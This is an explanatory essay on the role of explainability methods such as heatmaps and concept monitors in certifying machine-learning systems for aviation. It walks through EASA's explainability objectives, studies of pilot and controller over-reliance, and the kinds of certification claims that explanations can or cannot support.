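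*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) asked pilots to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover, and the researchers counted choosing Hanover without considering the traffic there as over-reliance. Pilots who saw recommendations were six times as likely to do this as pilots without AI support. However, each group had only eight pilots, and the 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The comparison also tested recommendations, not explanations of them.

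Explanations may not correct this effect. In experiments with lay users for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that explanations based on input features did not effectively reduce over-reliance. According to *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), air traffic controllers want explanations for documenting decisions but are less likely to seek them when the AI's advice matches their own approach. A controller could therefore miss the explanation when both the controller and the AI are wrong.

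Experts can still find faults when an explanation uses terms they work with. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents direct simulated traffic while a display showed which other aircraft each agent considered relevant. The controllers noticed that one agent was too cautious about a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, since their speeds differed by only 12 knots. These were early design sessions without a comparison group, so they show that controllers can make such a diagnosis, but not how often they would.

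Changing when people see a model's advice may help more than changing the explanation. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to form their own judgement before seeing it. This order is possible for a weld inspector but rarely for a driver.

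## What explanations can contribute to a certification case

An operator needs an explanation to make one decision well, but before the first flight, an authority needs evidence that holds for every flight. An applicant therefore builds a *certification case*, a set of claims about the product with evidence for each. For a runway detector, one claim might be that it finds runways at the required rate, and another that it doesn't depend on the grass. A heatmap that is useful evidence for one claim can be nearly worthless for another.

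### What EASA asks for

In March 2024, EASA released Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems share work with a person, and Level 3 systems act largely on their own. Issue 02 doesn't yet cover Level 3. The paper is not binding, and EASA describes its objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance, but applicants can follow them until formal rules exist.

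EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, which conflicts with the view of Durand and colleagues. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results.

The paper also limits how critical a learned component may be. For now, EASA will accept a component trained on labelled data only if it is level C or lower. In the landing design that Durand and colleagues describe, failing to detect the runway counts as a major failure, which normally means level C, so their detector would fall just inside the limit.

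#### Engineers, authorities and investigators

The first nine explainability objectives serve people who need to look inside the system:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet those needs |
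| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the declared operating conditions |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it |

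Under EXP-02, explanations should support at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the model, and, most ambitiously, showing that the model has no unintended behaviours.

EASA mentions heatmaps only under EXP-03. For global explanations of convolutional networks, it mentions pictures of what a filter responds to, generated images, and the inputs that activate the network most. For explanations of a single output, it mentions local approximations such as LIME, activation displays, and saliency maps. EASA calls these methods illustrative and expects them to change with research. EXP-03 sets no fidelity test or minimum score for a method.

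The list comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software using machine learning. The project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system for spotting other aircraft as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current public version of the project's report, describes a modest aim for the work on explainability, which was to survey existing techniques and identify which gaps in learning assurance they could fill, "if any". A disclaimer adds that nothing in the report should create expectations about future certification. The project also ended before researchers published CRAFT, the impossibility theorems or the tests with planted cues. An applicant can therefore cite EASA's list to show that a method is relevant, but not that it works.

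The remaining six objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, do not require a heatmap. A detector can meet EXP-04 by estimating its own uncertainty. For EXP-05, the monitor has to check both the range and the distribution of the inputs, since an image with ordinary brightness and contrast can still show a kind of terrain that was missing from the training data. The monitor built from 34 concepts in the 2026 study of runway images is one attempt at this, so concept methods may be more useful here than attribution.

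Airlines use the recordings to check that crews operate the system safely, manufacturers to look for drift from the conditions they had assumed, and investigators to reconstruct accidents. For accident investigation, EASA expects crash-resistant memory on board that keeps its data for long periods without power, and tools for converting the data into a form people can analyse. The record must allow investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. Investigators who have the exact version of the network can compute as many heatmaps as they like, provided they also have the camera frame.

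EASA also says that learning assurance has to establish confidence in the model's performance and intended behaviour before explanations can be useful, and that "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical". An applicant therefore can't use convincing heatmaps to make up for a weak test set.

Some of the evidence can carry over when a manufacturer reuses an approved model. If the model moves to another airport, EXP-03 applies again. If only the onboard computer changes, EASA expects no change under EXP-03, although EXP-04 to EXP-09 still apply. That seems reasonable when the new computer gives the same results. If engineers have to compress the network to fit the new computer, it would be sensible to recompute some of the heatmaps, because the compressed network computes a slightly different function.

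#### Pilots and controllers

Another ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concern the people who use the system at work. How much they need depends on how much authority the system has:

| Level | EASA's example | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Cockpit display that points out other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing requirements |
| 1B | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to support the user's own decision |
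| 2A | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate with it |
| 2B | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate towards a shared goal |
| 3A | System that lets one person manage several drones | Enough to override a decision |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

A detector that only outlines the runway on a display closely resembles the example for Level 1A, so EASA would probably not ask for any new explanation for the pilot. This is the case even though heatmaps seem designed to explain why the detector reported a runway there.

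From Level 1B upwards, explanations should be clear, relevant, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. Timing depends on the situation. If a system can lower the undercarriage by itself, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens, and the explanation can come afterwards. A pilot trained on how the system works can often interpret its behaviour without any message on a screen. EASA calls this latent explainability.

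Two of these objectives imply different aims for an explanation. Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the user can judge from it whether a decision is appropriate. But the guidance on EXP-13 suggests that users with little trust in a system may want more detail to build trust and accept its decision. Given the evidence on over-reliance, helping users judge decisions seems the safer aim. An explanation that leads a pilot to reject bad advice is successful even if the pilot then trusts the system less.

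In objective EXP-17, EASA asks the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests how an applicant might comply with most of its objectives about an explanation's qualities, but not with this one. The DEEL white paper had listed the acceptability of an explanation as an open challenge in 2021, and EASA made it an objective three years later.

#### Rules in preparation

EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, this work is based on Issue 02 of the concept paper. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that explainability is a key element of the proposed framework and that a second notice will connect the framework to existing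 aviation regulations. Until then, applicants have general specifications but no settled way to use them to get a particular aircraft approved.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that it keeps the division between explanations for users and explanations for engineers and authorities. The essay also reports that the applicant shows that an output occurred inside the conditions declared for the system, instead of tracing it back to a written rule. EASA calls this a proxy for traceability, and it depends on describing and monitoring those conditions, not on explaining the network.

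EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The paper described transparency and explainability broadly, as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. A well-written manual would supply much of this information.

The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is ED-324/ARP6983, from a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. The group was still working on it when Issue 02 appeared, and EASA said it would use the group's progress, in part, to complete its own suggestions for compliance. The September 2026 paper does not mention the standard, so an applicant should check the standard's status before building a case around it.

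### Claim: the model works for the right reasons

Suppose that an applicant submits heatmaps in which the runway is bright and the grass is dark, and claims that the detector recognises runways for the right reasons. The argument has four premises:

1. The heatmaps match what the network computed.
2. The bright areas show which features the network used, as well as where they are.
3. What holds for these images holds for all operating conditions.
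4. The features are the right ones.

Everything else depends on the first premise, but the evidence for it is weak because fidelity metrics are unreliable for single heatmaps and randomisation tests can only eliminate bad methods.

The second premise fails for ordinary heatmaps because they show where the features are but not what they are. A named concept can supply that information only after someone has tested whether the name is accurate. The third premise depends on how the heatmaps were sampled, and those in a report are seldom a random sample.

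The fourth premise gets the least attention. Engineers have no complete description of a runway to check the features against. They can recognise some reasons as clearly wrong, such as relying on the grass, but others are debatable. If the detector relies partly on the pattern of taxiways, that may be a sensible use of context, or it may make the detector fail at an airfield with a different layout.

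There is still a good argument for this kind of evidence, because no test set covers every condition and an authority always has to extrapolate from the tests to the flights. Good results in France are a reason to expect good results in Morocco if the detector relies on painted markings, but not if it relies on grass. Accuracy figures from green airfields don't show which of the two it relies on.

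The applicant could claim that the detector still reports a runway when the grass is removed, and test this directly. This is narrower than claiming that the detector uses the right features, so it is easier to support. In the toy detector, removing the grass lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.75, which is still above the threshold of 0.5. One run shows this for one image, and a larger set of altered images can show how often the detector still reports a runway.

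The detector still misses the runway when snow covers both the grass and the edge lines, and testing each change alone would not have revealed this. An explanation that shows interactions, such as a total Sobol index well above the first-order index, could suggest which combinations to test.

### Claim: no unintended behaviour remains

EASA's third goal under EXP-02 is for explanations to help expose network behaviour that no requirement calls for, as tracing does for conventional software. A claim to have met this goal depends on any unintended behaviour having been visible in the explanations that someone examined.

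The planted-cue tests are direct evidence against this premise, since heatmaps helped little in finding a cue that nobody had mentioned. Concept methods can also miss rare cues, because these tend to end up in the residue.

Even perfect heatmaps would not be enough. Suppose that an unwanted behaviour occurs in one approach out of ten thousand. A review of 1,000 randomly chosen approaches has less than a 10% chance of including a single case:

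1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

To have a 95% chance of seeing the problem, engineers would have to review about 30,000 approaches, and they would also have to recognise it. Dependence on grass is easier to find because it affects nearly every frame, so a few faithful heatmaps could reveal it before the detector fails. Heatmaps improve on black-box testing mainly for constant faults like this one. For behaviour that only a rare condition triggers, they have the same sampling problem as any other test.

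Formal proofs can support a claim that unintended behaviour is absent, but only within a defined region of inputs, and for camera images that region has so far been very small. According to mefby, EASA accepts in Proposed Issue 03 that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. An applicant can then realistically claim to have looked for unintended behaviour in specified ways, and that monitors will detect inputs outside the tested conditions. Reviewing heatmaps can be one of those ways. If it is, the certification case should state how many images engineers reviewed, how they selected them, and what share of deliberately planted cues they found.

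### Claim: a particular defect exists

Suppose a heatmap highlights grass, and an engineer suspects that the detector relies on it. To test this, the engineer replaces the grass with sand in a set of images and runs the detector again. If the detections disappear, but remain after a control edit of similar size, the detector does have this defect. The experiment supports that claim even if the heatmap came from a poor method or the suspicion was a lucky guess.

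Finding a defect requires much less fidelity than proving that there is none. Suppose that one in ten detectors has a hidden cue, and that a review of heatmaps performs poorly, raising an alarm for 60% of the detectors with a cue and 30% of those without one.

| Result of the review | Probability of a hidden cue | What the engineer can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 10% | |
| Alarm | 18% | Test the suspected cue |
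| No alarm | 6% | Nothing in particular |

Of 100 detectors, 33 would raise an alarm, and six of those would have a real defect. The engineer would run between five and six experiments for every defect found, which is well worth doing if each takes an afternoon. Because the experiments correct the false alarms, poor heatmaps add to the engineer's work without reducing accuracy.

A review that finds no hidden cue can't be corrected in the same way. For that result to lower the probability of a hidden cue from 10% to 0.1%, with the same rate of false alarms, the review would have to catch 99.4% of hidden cues. No published test suggests that any explanation method comes close. Reviewing more images helps only if the misses are independent, and they may not be, because a method that can't show blur in one image probably can't show it in the next.

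Explanations have found defects in real models, including the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag and the confused labels in the emotion classifier. In both cases, a separate check confirmed the fault. But heatmaps can also mark a cue that the network doesn't depend on, so a manufacturer that rejected models based on heatmaps alone would discard some good ones.

Proving a defect can improve the certification case, though the defect itself is not evidence for approval. The engineers can collect images of desert and snow, retrain the detector, and repeat the sand experiment to show that the fault is gone. They should include the repeated experiment in the case as evidence and keep the heatmap in the record of how they found the problem. The retrained detector is a new network that may have picked up a different cue, so they also have to search for defects again.

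### Claim: a crew can use the output safely

This claim holds only if the crew make better decisions with the explanation than without it, in the time they have, including when the system is wrong. Fidelity alone does not establish this, since Colin and colleagues found that it did not predict usefulness.

Existing studies have produced mixed results, as with the factory workers and radiologists tested by Senoner and colleagues. These results don't necessarily apply to a pilot on final approach, who has seconds rather than minutes.

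Aviation at least has an established way to examine such claims. For large aeroplanes, the certification specification CS 25.1302 requires the flight deck design to help prevent crew errors and let the crew manage those that still occur. EASA considers this specification a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. An applicant could run simulator sessions in which the detector is sometimes wrong, and compare how often crews catch the error with and without the explanation.

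Such trials need many wrong outputs. The share of errors the radiologists overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. To detect a drop like that at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need about 800 wrong outputs in each group, even if every decision were independent. Few simulator campaigns are that large, and a trial that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it.

Designers may also be able to show pilots a confidence indication, or a warning that the camera image lies outside the tested conditions, instead of a heatmap. Pilots can read either one faster than a heatmap and use it to decide when to stop relying on the detector. Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, training should include procedures for such warnings, and users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. The warnings also need testing with crews, but it is clearer what a pilot should do in response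 to them than to a heatmap.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) used explanation methods to produce evidence for the safety case of a system that advises doctors when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. They placed this evidence in a structured safety argument to show which claims it supported. They concluded that explanation methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves.

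*Artificial Intelligence Explainability* (2021), by McDermid, Jia, Habli and a colleague, emphasises that a model should be explained together with the human decisions behind it. This is good advice for the runway detector. A heatmap might show that the detector relies on grass, but the reason is probably that somebody collected images from airfields in one climate. An authority can examine that decision without any attribution method.

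Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the approach altogether for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. The DEEL workgroup made a similar point in its remark about complete causal models.

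Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. The argument is harder to apply to camera images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify by comparing parts of the image with learned examples called prototypes. But the comparison still uses learned activations, so when two patches both look like painted stripes to an engineer, the network may have matched them for some other reason.

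The argument is strong against explanations that must stand in for the whole model, such as those used to show that it works for the right reasons or has no unintended behaviour. It is weaker against explanations that only have to suggest an experiment. Heatmaps that are wrong for a tenth of all images can still prompt an engineer to test whether the model relies on the grass.

The choice is also less stark for an aircraft than for a model on its own. If conventional subsystems monitor the detector, as in the landing design by Durand and colleagues, the monitor can be the part that has to be understandable. The certification case then depends on showing that the monitor catches dangerous outputs. Rudin's proposal works best where a simple model performs well enough. The logical rules in the NOTAM project performed well enough only with a person choosing from a short list, which was acceptable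 for sorting notices but would not be for finding a runway.

### When the explanation software needs qualification

Explanations come from software, and software has faults, such as the bug in Xplique's MuFidelity score. If an applicant relies on such a score, the authority may reasonably ask for evidence about the program that computed it.

In aviation, this evidence is called *tool qualification*. DO-178C requires it when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the tool's output, and the companion standard DO-330 describes the process. A tool that only helps with checking can't introduce an error into the aircraft, but it can fail to reveal one, and it normally needs the lowest of five qualification levels. It needs a higher level if the applicant uses its results to justify dropping other activities for level A or B software.

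EASA takes the same view of AI-based tools in its September 2026 paper. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, qualification may be unnecessary. If safety work depends on output that nobody has checked in this way, the applicant should qualify the tool, and more strictly where the risk is greater. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists tools as a separate strand of EASA's work from 2024 to 2027, beside rulemaking and the concept paper. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the systems shown in Cologne in September 2026 included AI for certification as well as for cockpits.

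Whether explanation software needs qualification depends on the claim it supports. If a heatmap highlights grass and an engineer then replaces the grass with sand to test the model, the test checks the heatmap independently, so a bug in the heatmap program can only waste time. If an applicant cites a heatmap that doesn't highlight grass as a reason not to test for the influence of grass, no one has checked the program's output, so the program needs qualification. If a pilot sees the heatmap in flight, the program that draws it is part of the airborne system and needs assurance in its own right.

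Qualifying an attribution tool at the lowest level looks feasible. The applicant would specify what the tool must do, such as computing Shapley values to within 0.01 for a given baseline, and test it on functions with known answers. The toy detector could be one of these functions, with correct values of 0.50, 0.20, 0.25 and 0. Methods that draw random masks would need a fixed seed or a stated tolerance. The applicant would also have to fix and record the software version and default settings.

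A tool that uses a language model to label concepts is harder to qualify. No formula gives the right label for a concept, so a test can only compare the model's labels with those of people. Having an engineer check every label the case uses would be simpler and would remove the need to rely on the model.

Qualification shows that a program calculates what its specification requires. Guided Backprop could easily qualify because its rule is precise and simple to code, even though its heatmaps hardly depend on the network's last layer.
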